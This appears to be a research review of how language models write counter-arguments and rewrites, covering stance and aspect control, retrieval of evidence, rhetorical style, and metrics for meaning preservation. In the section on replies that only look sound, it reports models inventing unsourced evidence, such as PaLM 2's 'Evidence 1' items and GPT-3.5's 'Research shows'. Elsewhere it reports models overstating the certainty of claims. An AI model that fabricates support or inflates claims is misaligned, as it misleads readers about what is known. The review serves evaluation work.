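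| Model | Followed "good idea" prompts | Followed "bad idea" prompts | Refusals, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 97.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT Chat Latest | 83.3% | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.2% | 97.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

A request for a counter-argument most resembles the "bad idea" prompts, where every model complied at least 97% of the time. They were much more reliable than PaLM 2, which argued for the wrong side in about a tenth of cases. The models were less reliable when asked to support a proposal, and refusals can't explain the difference. GPT refused only 0.2% of all prompts but missed the requested side in nearly 17% of the "good idea" prompts, so most of those misses must have been texts that were balanced or opposed the proposal. Bruinsma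 and colleagues had not yet finished checking the judge's labels against human coders, which matters most for distinguishing a balanced text from one that mildly supports the proposal.

When users name no side, the stance of the text depends on the model. GPT's texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok's were mostly one-sided support on 50. No model mostly opposed any proposal. The prompts' wording may be partly responsible, since one of the "neutral" prompts asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

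Models refuse more often in some other settings. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) added a short biography of the user to prompts on political topics. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. For two Llama models, refusal rates differed by 8 to 17 percentage points depending on the user's stated ideology or race. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations that asked directly for its own view, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 8.8%. When the user argued a position instead, no model refused more than about 1% of the time. Someone who wants a counter-argument will therefore probably do better by stating a view and asking for a reply than by asking what the model thinks.

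Averages can also hide uneven treatment of different topics. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about subjects on opposite sides of American politics. GPT-5.5 wrote ten headed sections when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations. Either answer might be defensible alone, but a user preparing both sides of a debate would get a much stronger case for one of them.

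Phan and colleagues also scored each answer for how directly it did what the prompt asked, with lower marks for refusing, hedging or presenting both sides. Seven leading models averaged between 64% and 88%. Reinforcement learning, a method that rewards preferred outputs, raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 52% to 95% using about 1,000 prompts. It also made the model's treatment of paired topics more even. But a high score isn't always what a reader needs, because a counter-argument that concedes a fair point would lose marks for hedging, much as it did under Alshomary and Wachsmuth's stance ranking.

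### Getting the strength right

The author writing about nuclear power opposed expansion, which is a milder position than wanting every plant closed. A model limited to the labels "for" and "against" can't represent that difference, so *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) used five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Nine models wrote arguments of up to 100 words on 112 debating propositions. A fresh copy of the same model then classified each argument by stance.

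The original stance was recovered between 44% and 69% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Most of GPT-5.4's errors were about the strength of the stance. It recovered the exact stance in only 59% of cases, but its figures imply that it kept the same side (for, against or neutral) about 92% of the time. A second version told the model to check the text as an impartial reviewer would, and let it reason before answering.

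| Requested stance | GPT-5.4, exact stance recovered | With review and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 91.8% |

By default, the model usually wrote strong agreement when asked for moderate agreement. Review and reasoning corrected much of this and raised the overall success rate to 77.5%, but results for neutral texts got somewhat worse. Liu and colleagues tried worked examples and shuffled answer options on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and found that they made almost no difference.

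Errors by the model judging the arguments may explain why GPT-5.4 appears to exaggerate almost every moderate view it writes up. To check this, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on one proposition, that the use of AI should be abandoned. When the requested stance was "disagree", most readers recognised moderate disagreement, whereas the judging model classified the same texts as strong disagreement. When the requested stance was "agree", the error was in the texts themselves, because people judged that all 20 argued against abandoning AI, the opposite of the requested stance.

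One proposition can't show how often either problem occurs. The prompt may have made both problems worse, since it gave the stance as a letter that the model had to look up in a list, and few users would ask that way. Liu and colleagues noticed that reversals often involved negation or words such as "ban", a kind of wording that ArgU also handled badly. A user who wants an argument against a ban is probably safer asking for one in favour of allowing the thing, and stating its intended conclusion in full.

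### Keeping to the aspect

Researchers have tested aspect control in current models much less than stance control. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it. Its system builds an argument in three steps and assigns each step a subtopic and a form. In an argument for banning single-use plastics, one step might cover the success of existing bans and take the form of an example. The system imposes the form by writing the step's first words, such as "For example", and the model continues from there. It conveys the subtopic through a note inserted into the model's reasoning.

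Across 1,000 arguments, GPT-5-mini judged that 99.7% of steps had the assigned form and 87.8% covered the assigned subtopic. In the finished arguments, the figures were 96.2% and 93.5%. Forcing the opening words evidently works better than describing the content. The subtopic figures are higher than the 74% to 79% that Schiller and colleagues reported, but having a model judge what a passage discusses is a more lenient test than searching for particular words. All 1,000 arguments took the same side of one topic, so the experiment did not test whether a model can keep the same aspect while switching stance, as a counter-argument requires.

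Some evidence suggests that staying relevant to a post is harder for models than countering it. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models in two ways each and had three annotators rate the models' replies to 50 ChangeMyView posts from 1 to 5. In all eight cases, the replies scored higher for countering the post than for relevance. The best model scored 3.49 for countering and 2.67 for relevance. These models are much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots, so the gap may have narrowed since.

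Ajjour and colleagues also give a reason for caution about using models as judges. They tested GPT-4.1 on six tasks, including stance classification and aspect detection, and it averaged an F1 of 0.66 when given a few worked examples. The score is low partly because a detected aspect counted only if it matched the annotators' choice of words exactly. Even so, a judge with this score could miss an argument that names the right aspect but relies on another.

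Bamberger and colleagues could keep the final argument faithful to its plan by assembling it strictly from the planned steps, but this tended to make the prose stilted. Giving the model more freedom to rephrase improved the prose, but the text then followed the plan less closely.

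## Adding evidence and choosing a style

A reply can take the right side and address the right aspect without giving anyone a reason to believe it. "Deep rock can hold the waste" is a bare assertion without evidence, such as the fact that Finland has dug a repository for spent fuel more than 400 metres down. A language model may reproduce that fact from its training, but it can just as fluently write a similar claim that is false. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input.

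Some researchers have tested retrieval and style together, since a reply can present the same fact in a list of evidence or in a question to the author. In the main experiments, from 2018 to 2026, people or models rated the resulting replies. None of the experiments measured whether readers changed their own views.

### From a post to a sourced reply

Hua and Wang (2018), in *Neural Argument Generation Augmented with Externally Retrieved Evidence*, set the pattern for later systems. Theirs answers a ChangeMyView post in five steps:

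1. It forms one search query per sentence of the post, using phrases that contain the post's most distinctive words. For a post about letting the government view private emails, one query was "the government, my e-mails, national security".
2. It fetches the five Wikipedia articles that best match each query.
3. It ranks the paragraphs in those articles, and then the sentences, by how closely their wording matches the post. An average post ends up with 67 sentences of evidence.
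4. It plans the reply as a list of short talking points, such as "right to privacy".
5. It writes the reply from the post, a sample of the evidence and the talking points.

To teach the system to plan, Hua and Wang searched Wikipedia with the text of each human reply and treated retrieved phrases that shared words with the reply as its talking points. A new post has no reply, so the system has to search with the post's own words. That finds passages on the same subject, but nothing directs the search towards passages that count against the author's view.

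Evidence made the replies less generic. More than 75% of the outputs from a similar network without evidence contained a stock phrase such as "I don't think so", compared with 16.2% for the full system. Three judges also rated replies to 30 posts from 1 to 5. The full system scored higher than the network without evidence for informativeness (1.6 against 1.2) and relevance (1.8 against 1.4), but lower for grammar (2.5 against 3.3). The retrieved sentences, simply pasted together, beat both systems, scoring 3.7 for informativeness, 3.3 for relevance and 4.5 for grammar. The full system's weak point was its writing. Language models now write much better, but finding evidence relevant to the argument is still difficult.

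A year later, *Argument Generation with Retrieval, Planning, and Realization* (Hua, Hu and Wang, 2019) extended the search to 12 million articles from Wikipedia and news outlets. Its planner chose each sentence's style of language as well as its talking points.

### Searching with questions

A fixed collection of articles goes out of date and may contain nothing on a narrow topic. Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025), in *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, therefore searched the web while generating each counter-argument. Their software generates five critical questions about the argument and uses them as queries. For the nuclear sentence, one might be "Has any country built a permanent store for nuclear waste?" These questions are meant to expose weaknesses in the argument, whereas Hua and Wang's queries only repeated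 its words. The search results, about 5,500 words on average, go into the prompt, and the model writes a counter-argument of at most three sentences.

The test set contained 150 arguments from ChangeMyView, all on topics where facts could make a difference. The researchers had condensed each argument to three sentences. Two models, Command R+ with 104 billion parameters and Mistral-7B with 7 billion, wrote counter-arguments with and without the search. Four crowd workers then rated a sample of 75 counter-arguments, some written by people, for opposition, relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness, each on a scale of 1 to 3.

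Both models ranked higher overall with the search than without it, and the versions with search also scored highest on persuasiveness and relatedness. The larger model, Command R+, also did well without the search, with the best score for opposition and one of the two best for factuality. The human counter-arguments came last, but the researchers had used a model and hand editing to cut them from about 30 sentences to three, so their low rank is weak evidence of how well people write.

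Models don't always use the evidence they are given. Yeginbergen and colleagues compared each sentence of a reply with each sentence of the evidence and counted a similarity above 70% as use. By that test, Command R+ used the evidence in 82% of its replies and Mistral-7B in 51%. The test doesn't show whether a fact came from the search results or from the model's training.

On sensitive topics such as religion and politics, the models often generalised instead of citing particular facts. On highly controversial ones, they tended to begin by acknowledging the author's view, despite instructions not to, and this used up much of their three sentences. Raters often preferred these vaguer replies to ones that went straight to the facts, perhaps because they liked the tact or because a general claim gives a reader less to doubt. Ratings may be a poor guide to persuasiveness, since experiments with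 persuasive chatbots have found that replies with more information tend to persuade more, and also to be less accurate.

*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) moved the search into the planning step. The system first describes the likely audience, then divides the argument into subtopics and decides whether each should rely on logic, emotion, credibility or evidence. It searches separately for each subtopic that needs facts. With GPT-5.4 as judge, its arguments beat those of four simpler methods in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

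The gains in factual accuracy were smaller. On ChangeMyView posts with GPT-5-mini as the writer, the judge gave ARGUS 3.99 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.94 when the same model only revised its own draft. On another dataset, self-revision scored slightly higher (4.08 against 4.03). ARGUS also models its audience and revises its drafts, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of searching. The "resistant" readers in Hu's persuasion test were models playing a role.

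### When the evidence is beside the point

In ArgBench, Ajjour and colleagues used 50 ChangeMyView posts that came with the older kind of evidence, Hua and Wang's Wikipedia sentences and key phrases. Each of the four models had two versions, one trained on this task and one trained only on other tasks in the benchmark. Each version replied to every post, and the three annotators rated the 400 replies. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the version trained on this task and the second is for the version trained on other tasks.

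| Model | Argumentativeness | Countering | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 22B | 3.49 / 2.68 | 3.49 / 2.81 | 2.67 / 2.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.23 / 2.51 | 3.19 / 2.74 | 2.65 / 2.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.12 / 2.46 | 3.12 / 2.75 | 2.53 / 2.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2.25 / 2.13 | 2.47 / 2.43 | 1.98 / 2.03 |

Argumentativeness means that the reply gives a viewpoint with a reason, and countering means that it opposes the post. Relevance here means how well the reply covers the supplied evidence and key phrases, so a reply can be on the subject of the post and still score low.

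Training on the task helped in every case except Phi's relevance. Without it, all four models were better at opposing the post than at giving reasons. The relevance scores are low throughout, perhaps partly because some of the supplied evidence was irrelevant. One post argued that quoting constitutional amendments does not settle what the law should be. The evidence supplied for it concerned "bad faith" and included a hypochondriac's complaints, the Catholic Church's view of heretics and a definition from Jean-Paul Sartre. The model sensibly left all of it out, but the relevance scale penalises such omissions.

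More seriously, after partly agreeing with the author, the reply objected that the amendments "are the law of the land". The author had already accepted that and explained why it didn't matter.

### Facts or questions

Verma and colleagues kept the evidence the same and varied how the models were to present it. For each of 2,000 political posts they took passages from the 2019 collection of 12 million articles, then prompted each model three times:

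- The plain prompt asked for a reply that used the evidence and was convincing.
- The justification prompt asked for fact-reporting or fact-checking, common ground, and personal or statistical evidence with references.
- The reciprocity prompt asked for questions that would draw out the author's opinions or information.

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Koala-13B, fine-tuned versions of both, and PaLM 2. The published version of the study, *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2025), added GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1, which raised the number of counter-arguments from 32,000 to 38,000.

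One post proposed that parents who refuse to vaccinate a child should sign a form accepting responsibility if the child dies. In the justification style, GPT-3.5 called the idea "misguided and unfair" and defended parents' right to make medical decisions. In the reciprocity style, it asked whether accountability was the best approach and what would happen if a child had an allergic reaction to the vaccine. The supplied evidence included the fear that unvaccinated children put others at risk. If anything, this supports the proposal, as can be expected when the search uses the post's own words.

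The style instructions had uneven effects on GPT-3.5. An automatic classifier's reciprocity score rose from 0.09 with the plain prompt to 0.49 with the reciprocity prompt. The justification prompt made no visible difference to the justification score, which was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the plain prompt.

Verma and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between evidence and style. This is plausible for replies of about 120 words, where each question to the author leaves less room for facts. The main support is that GPT-3.5's plain replies overlapped more with human replies to the same posts (0.33) than its replies in either style did (0.17). Crowd workers also gave the plain version higher median ratings for grammar and logic. However, replies in the justification style scored higher than plain replies on a separate automatic measure of argument quality (0.81 against 0.74). Overlap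 with a human reply is also a rough measure of evidence, because the human may not have cited any. The trade-off seems real for short texts, but these figures don't show how large it is.

Verma and colleagues collected 10,000 rankings from 1,879 people. Each person saw a post with one human reply and three by GPT-3.5, and ranked the four replies by persuasiveness. A lower average rank means a more persuasive reply.

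| Style | Human replies | GPT-3.5 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | 2.19 | 2.56 |
| Reciprocity | 2.24 | 2.93 |

The preference for human writing held in both styles. Verma and colleagues also say that people preferred reciprocal replies to evidence-based ones, but evidence-based replies did better on these averages, especially for GPT-3.5. The published version instead reports that people preferred styled replies to the models' original ones. It still places the models' writing below human writing in rhetorical quality and persuasiveness.

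The human replies made fewer, more specific claims and were less polite. They also varied more in how they agreed, expressed doubt and appealed to authority. *AI Argues Differently* (2025) found a similar contrast on ChangeMyView, where three language models' counter-arguments were closer to textbook arguments, more respectful and more positive than people's, but less varied in vocabulary.

The human replies were probably strong competition, because Verma and colleagues describe the ones in their source data as winning replies. All the models they tested are now old, so the human lead may not have lasted.

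### Telling the model what worries the author

A prompt can also describe the original author's concerns. In *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025) used tweets already labelled with concerns such as side effects, rushed approval or compulsory vaccination. One prompt asked GPT-4o-mini for a strong counter-argument. The other added a short description of each labelled concern and told the model to discuss it.

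Four raters, two vaccine-hesitant and two pro-vaccine, chose between the two replies to each of 100 tweets. Most raters preferred the reply from the prompt with label descriptions for 48 tweets and the reply from the plain prompt for 27, and they split evenly on 26. (The published counts add up to 101.) If the prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 48 to 27 would occur about one time in 50. However, the advantage was modest, with 58% of individual votes going to replies from the prompt with label descriptions, and the panel was small.

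The raters tended to choose the label-aware reply when it acknowledged the fears in the tweet and dealt with each of them. They tended to choose the plain reply when it was more concise or when the labels didn't fit the tweet well. One person tweeted that vaccination was against their religion and that Psalm 91 was the best protection. The raters preferred the plain reply, partly because it mentioned that many religious leaders endorse vaccination.

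New tweets don't come with labels, so Dhanuka and colleagues tried two ways of inferring the concerns. In the two-step method, a separate small model predicts the concerns and passes them to the model that writes the reply. In the other, a reasoning prompt tells a single model to identify the concerns and then answer them. The two-step method's replies shared more two-word sequences with GPT-4o-mini's label-aware replies. With Gemma, it scored 19.4 against 15.5 for the single prompt, and with Llama, 14.1 against 12.1. These scores measure how closely each method imitates GPT-4o-mini, and nobody rated whether the two-step replies were more convincing or more accurate.

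### Catching replies that only look sound

Asking for evidence can lead a model to make some up. Verma and colleagues asked PaLM 2 to answer a post that called privacy a fundamental human right, using the justification style. The passages printed with the example are about privacy policies and Google's advertising, but PaLM 2 wrote items headed "Evidence 1" and "Evidence 2" on the benefits of open data and data-driven journalism, without naming a source. GPT-3.5 wrote "Research shows" before a claim that too many safety measures might produce a weak generation, also without naming any research.

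A checker can catch this by comparing each factual claim with the supplied passages, using an entailment test or a human reader, and by looking up every source the reply names. A claim that rests on unnamed research should count as unsupported. Even a claim that matches its passage may be worthless if the passage contains no real evidence. One passage supplied as evidence in the data was a remark by someone who was "not sure what you mean by" censorship. Verma and colleagues assumed for their study that the retrieval worked perfectly, and they recommend checking the replies for accuracy before training a model on them.

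Evidence can also be true but irrelevant. In answer to a post that called voting for either Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump morally reprehensible, Hua and Wang's search returned a sentence saying that people sometimes consider vote trading morally reprehensible. The sentence shares words with the post, but vote trading is a different practice. Hua and Wang tested relevance by having a separately trained model pick out the reply to a post from among five written for other posts. The model ranked the right reply first 91% of the time for the best version of their system and 59% of the time for the network without evidence. But this test mainly detects a shared topic, so the vote-trading sentence might well pass it. A better check is to delete the evidence and see whether the counter-argument gets weaker.

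Other replies are fluent and accurate but don't rebut anything. One tweet in the vaccine study objected to a nationwide vaccine "so that people can get injected with it", and was labeled compulsory vaccination. The plain reply explained that vaccines are safe and effective but never mentioned compulsion. It would pass a stance check because it is clearly pro-vaccine. A reader can detect the problem by writing down the original author's conclusion and asking whether someone could accept the whole reply and still hold that conclusion. Here they could, since a person can trust vaccines and oppose mandates. The countering ratings in ArgBench address the same problem, but Hua and Wang's count of stock phrases detects only the crudest cases.

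Automatic similarity scores can miss dangerous errors. In a pilot with 40 tweets, Dhanuka and colleagues compared models' replies with human ones. One tweet's author planned to catch COVID-19 and take hydroxychloroquine, a drug that does not work against it. TinyLLaMA, a very small model, replied that widespread use of the drug and other treatments "could help in controlling the spread of the virus and save lives". GPT-4o-mini correctly called the drug discredited. Yet across the pilot, both models' replies had the same average similarity to the human replies, 0.84.

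Similar scores in ArgBench ranged only from 0.79 to 0.83 for the four models trained on the task, although annotators rated the best and worst more than a point apart. Model judges come closer to human opinion. In the study by Yeginbergen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with people's. But a model judge and crowd workers can agree on which reply is better without either having checked the facts.

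## Deciding what a rewrite must keep, and how to check it

People often disagree about whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) took 338 sentence pairs that earlier raters had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for similarity, and had a semantics expert and a student judge which were paraphrases. The two disagreed on 56 pairs and couldn't settle 13 of those by discussion. Only 109 of the 338 pairs ended up counting as paraphrases, so even a very high similarity rating is weak evidence that a rewrite has kept its meaning. It is easier to split "same meaning" into smaller questions and check each one separately.

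### The parts of a meaning

For an argument, the parts worth checking are these:

- **Stance**, including its scope (no new plants, or no plants at all).
- **Reasons.** An objection to waste should not turn into an objection to cost.
- **Facts**, meaning numbers, names and dates, and what each applies to.
- **Strength of claim**, which covers how sure the author sounds and whether they assert a cause or only a link.
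- **What readers infer about the writer**, such as how angry or extreme they are.

When someone asks for a politer version of their text, the rewrite should change the tone, and change anything else only if the author agrees.

Word choice can affect any of them, through denotation or connotation. A word's denotation is what it refers to, and its connotation is the attitude and associations it carries. If a rewrite of the nuclear sentence replaces "waste" with "filth", the word still refers to the same material, and the stance, reason, facts and strength stay the same, but the writer now sounds disgusted. The earlier rewrite's "deadly waste" changed more than the tone, because it added a claim that could be false.

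Some apparent synonyms change the literal meaning too. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small Microsoft model that turned a company's "track record on obligations" into its history with debts, which are only one kind of obligation. In an initial study for the same project, human raters generally tolerated reordering and synonyms but strongly penalised unsupported inferences and small shifts in fact or implied intent.

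### Four rewrites checked by hand

The nuclear sentence has 15 words: "Nuclear power should not be expanded because its waste stays radioactive for thousands of years." The simplest automatic check counts the words that the original and the rewrite share:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in original} + \text{words in rewrite}}$$

Deleting "not" from the original reverses its stance but keeps 14 of its 15 words, so the overlap is 28/29, or 0.97. The rewrite "We ought to build no more reactors, since what they leave behind is radioactive for millennia" keeps nearly all the meaning, but its overlap is only 4/31, or 0.13, because it shares just two of its 16 words, "radioactive" and "for", with the original.

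Two more rewrites fail less obviously. "Nuclear power should not be expanded because its plants take many years to build" gives a different reason from the original. If the original had said "should probably not be expanded", a rewrite that left out "probably" would drop a hedge, a word or phrase that limits how firmly the author commits to a claim. The table shows what an ideal version of each check would find.

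| Rewrite | Overlap | Stance | Aspect | Original entails rewrite? | Rewrite entails original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" deleted | 0.97 | Reversed | Same | No | No |
| "We ought to build no more reactors…" | 0.13 | Same | Same | Nearly | Yes |
| Reason swapped | 0.62 | Same | Changed | No | No |
| "Probably" dropped | 0.97 | Same | Same | No | Yes |

The only acceptable rewrite has by far the lowest overlap score. BLEU, a common measure that also counts shared sequences of words, has the same weakness. The entry is "nearly" because building no more reactors would also rule out replacing an old one, which isn't expansion. An author might not care about that difference, but a strict checker would notice it.

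### Similarity between embeddings

Embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, handle synonyms better. Software compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This should give "millennia" and "thousands of years" a high score. But a model learns embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and people use a sentence and its negation in similar contexts, so the two can also score as similar. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity is mainly about topic and leaves out negation.

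A similarity threshold can't separate good rewrites from bad ones when a sentence that reverses the meaning scores higher than one that keeps it. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a strong embedding model, to compare other sentences with "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a similar case, a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

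Truong and colleagues then trained MPNet further on sentences paired with their negated and hedged versions. The "hoax" score fell to 0.39 and the "no doubt" score rose to 0.85. On a test of matching two contrasting queries to the right documents, accuracy rose from 8% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. But the training treated a hedged sentence as a good match for the unhedged one, so the improved model may be no better at detecting when a rewritten argument drops a "probably".

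BERTScore compares texts word by word. It gives each word an embedding that depends on the sentence around it, then finds the closest partner for each word in the other text. For an original with words $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a rewrite with words $y_1,\dots,y_m$, one half of the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\text{sim}(x_i, y_j)$$

and the other half does the same from the rewrite's side. When a rewrite deletes "not" from the nuclear sentence, 14 of the 15 words still have an identical partner. Even if "not" matched nothing at all, $R$ would fall by only about a fifteenth, as long as the embeddings of the other words hardly changed.

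The same arithmetic lets a sentence with a wrong number score well. Moskvina, Kotnis and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes a Good Paraphrase*, collected pairs of similar sentences from German news. In one pair, damage of several hundred euros became damage of a million euros. The pair scored 0.83 on BERTScore, but reviewers rated its similarity of content at 0.10. Another pair, about whether Volkswagen had followed the rules, also scored 0.83 on BERTScore, but reviewers rated it 0.95. Both pairs got full marks on a separate score for factual correctness, which is meant to compare numbers, dates and names. That score also passed a pair in which one sentence said a fire broke out on Thursday evening and the other said Monday evening.

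### Entailment in both directions

Entailment comes closer to what an author means by "the same". *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) defines two texts $T_1$ and $T_2$ as paraphrases if each follows from the other together with shared background knowledge $B$:

$$T_1 \wedge B \models T_2 \quad \text{and} \quad T_2 \wedge B \models T_1$$

Checking entailment between the original and the rewrite requires background facts, such as the length of a millennium. The rewrite has added or strengthened something if the original doesn't entail it, and has lost or weakened something if it doesn't entail the original.

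Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, checked only whether the rewrite follows from the original, because they were looking for invented content. By their definition, "it is cold and windy" is an unfaithful version of "it is cold and wet", but "it is cold" is not. An argument needs a stricter test, since a rewrite that dropped every reason and kept only the conclusion, "Nuclear power should not be expanded", would also pass.

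Within that limit, entailment models did well at identifying which of two paraphrases was unfaithful. On the English examples, a small entailment model had an F1 of 0.90. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters averaged 0.86 over six prompts, but ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 depending on the wording. People had planted most of the errors in the paraphrases, such as a changed number or an added negation, and picking the worse of two sentences is easier than judging one alone.

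*RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) shows why it also matters whether the rewrite entails the original. When people rewrote texts according to instructions, entailment scores averaged 0.94 from original to rewrite and 0.95 in reverse. An early version of ChatGPT scored 0.95 and 0.87 on the same texts, so it added little but lost more. It also changed much less of the wording, with edits amounting to 13% of the original's length, compared with 71% for the human writers. An exact copy entails its original, so an entailment score means little without a measure of how much the text changed.

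Two-way entailment can be a stricter test than people's ordinary sense of a paraphrase. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports that, among sentence pairs annotators had labelled as paraphrases, entailment ran in both directions for only 64%, in one direction for 28%, and in neither for 8%. One pair in the last group differed over whether someone gets something or merely has a higher chance of getting it. For an argument, the stricter test is the right one, because an author who claims a higher chance of a result hasn't promised that result.

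Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, found that entailment models also struggle with what a text implies without saying it. This is a serious gap because people often leave their conclusions unstated. A rewrite of the text about execution and the right to life could keep every sentence roughly intact and still stop implying that the death penalty is wrong. The safest remedy is to write out the conclusion before running the check.

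### Stance and strength

A stance classifier can, in principle, detect the deleted "not", but not the swapped reason or the dropped hedge. It can also confuse tone with position. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, note that people can express the same stance in positive or negative language. For example, "A safe future for our grandchildren means no new reactors" opposes nuclear power in positive words. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), 41% of the texts arguing against something contained more positive than negative words, and both models studied relied on such cues. Such a classifier might wrongly reject a rewrite that only softened the author's tone.

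The strength of a claim needs a separate check. A list of hedges such as "may" and "probably" is a useful start, but it can miss changes in strength. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reviews research that separates uncertainty from other distinctions, such as association versus causation. Changing "living near a reactor is linked to cancer" to "living near a reactor causes cancer" makes the claim much stronger without removing a hedge. A sentence can also express doubt without any hedge word, for example by saying that further research is necessary.

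In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured changes in certainty by showing GPT-5.4-mini an original and its rewrite, without saying which was which, and asking which expressed the main finding with more certainty. They repeated the question with the order reversed and counted contradictory answers as ties. Five models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of one-sentence scientific findings when asked only to paraphrase them, and of up to 75% when asked to rewrite them as news. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models also changed certainty, with Claude Opus 4.7 doing so in 56% of the news rewrites. GPT-5.4-mini found a change in 24% of news sentences that people had written about the findings, although those writers were working under different conditions.

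These percentages depend on a judgement that people find difficult. When 129 people compared 240 pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. The judging model's correlation with the consensus was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average individual. So the overall tendency is believable, but the verdict on any single rewrite could easily be wrong, especially when the difference is slight.

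Telling models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty cut the rate of change in paraphrases only from 51% to 40%. The instructions also removed the bias in the changes, making increases and decreases about equally common. Weakening can distort an argument too. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that a rewriting model often put hedges before numbers, turning "30%" into "roughly 30%".

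### How well the measures agree with people

Researchers usually defend a similarity measure by showing that it correlates with human ratings. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) shows how much this correlation depends on the examples. The usual measures did well on existing data, including inappropriate arguments that models had rewritten. Pauli and colleagues then built 500 test cases. For each source sentence, one rewrite changed the style a lot but kept the content, while the other stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error, such as a swapped, missing or invented detail.

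| Measure | Existing rewritten arguments | Planted errors, all tasks | Planted errors, persuasive requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.59 | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

(Each figure is a correlation with people's ratings of how well the rewrite kept the content.)

Pauli and colleagues designed the test to make similarity misleading, so the last two columns don't show how these measures perform on average. But rewriting an argument to be more persuasive may well change its style a lot and its substance a little, and the similarity measures were of almost no use in such cases.

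The judge's high scores also have a weakness. Llama was told the target style of each rewrite so that it could accept changes that came from the style. One source headline said that the President of China lunched with the Brazilian President. In the positive version that was supposed to keep the content, the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch". That may be acceptable when the task is to make a headline cheerful, but in an argument it would be a new claim. A judge told that a text should be "more persuasive" might likewise accept exaggeration. Telling the judge exactly what may change, such as tone or length, is probably safer.

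Other studies found less of an advantage for model judges. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested measures on English sentences rewritten to reverse their sentiment or remove toxic language. GPT-4's ratings of content preservation correlated with people's at 0.42 for sentiment and 0.46 for toxicity. Cosine similarity did better for sentiment (0.54) but worse for toxicity (0.28), and BLEU was poor for both (0.24 and 0.14).

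High agreement between a model and human raters can also be misleading. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o gave paraphrases exactly the same mark out of five as human experts 83% of the time, yet the rank correlation between their marks was only 0.45. This can happen when most paraphrases are good and get the same high mark, in which case the agreement is weak evidence that the model can identify the few bad ones. The wording of the question also affects the result. A small Llama model rejected 9% of a set of true paraphrases when Michail and colleagues asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", but 35% when they asked whether the same sentences were "semantically equivalent".

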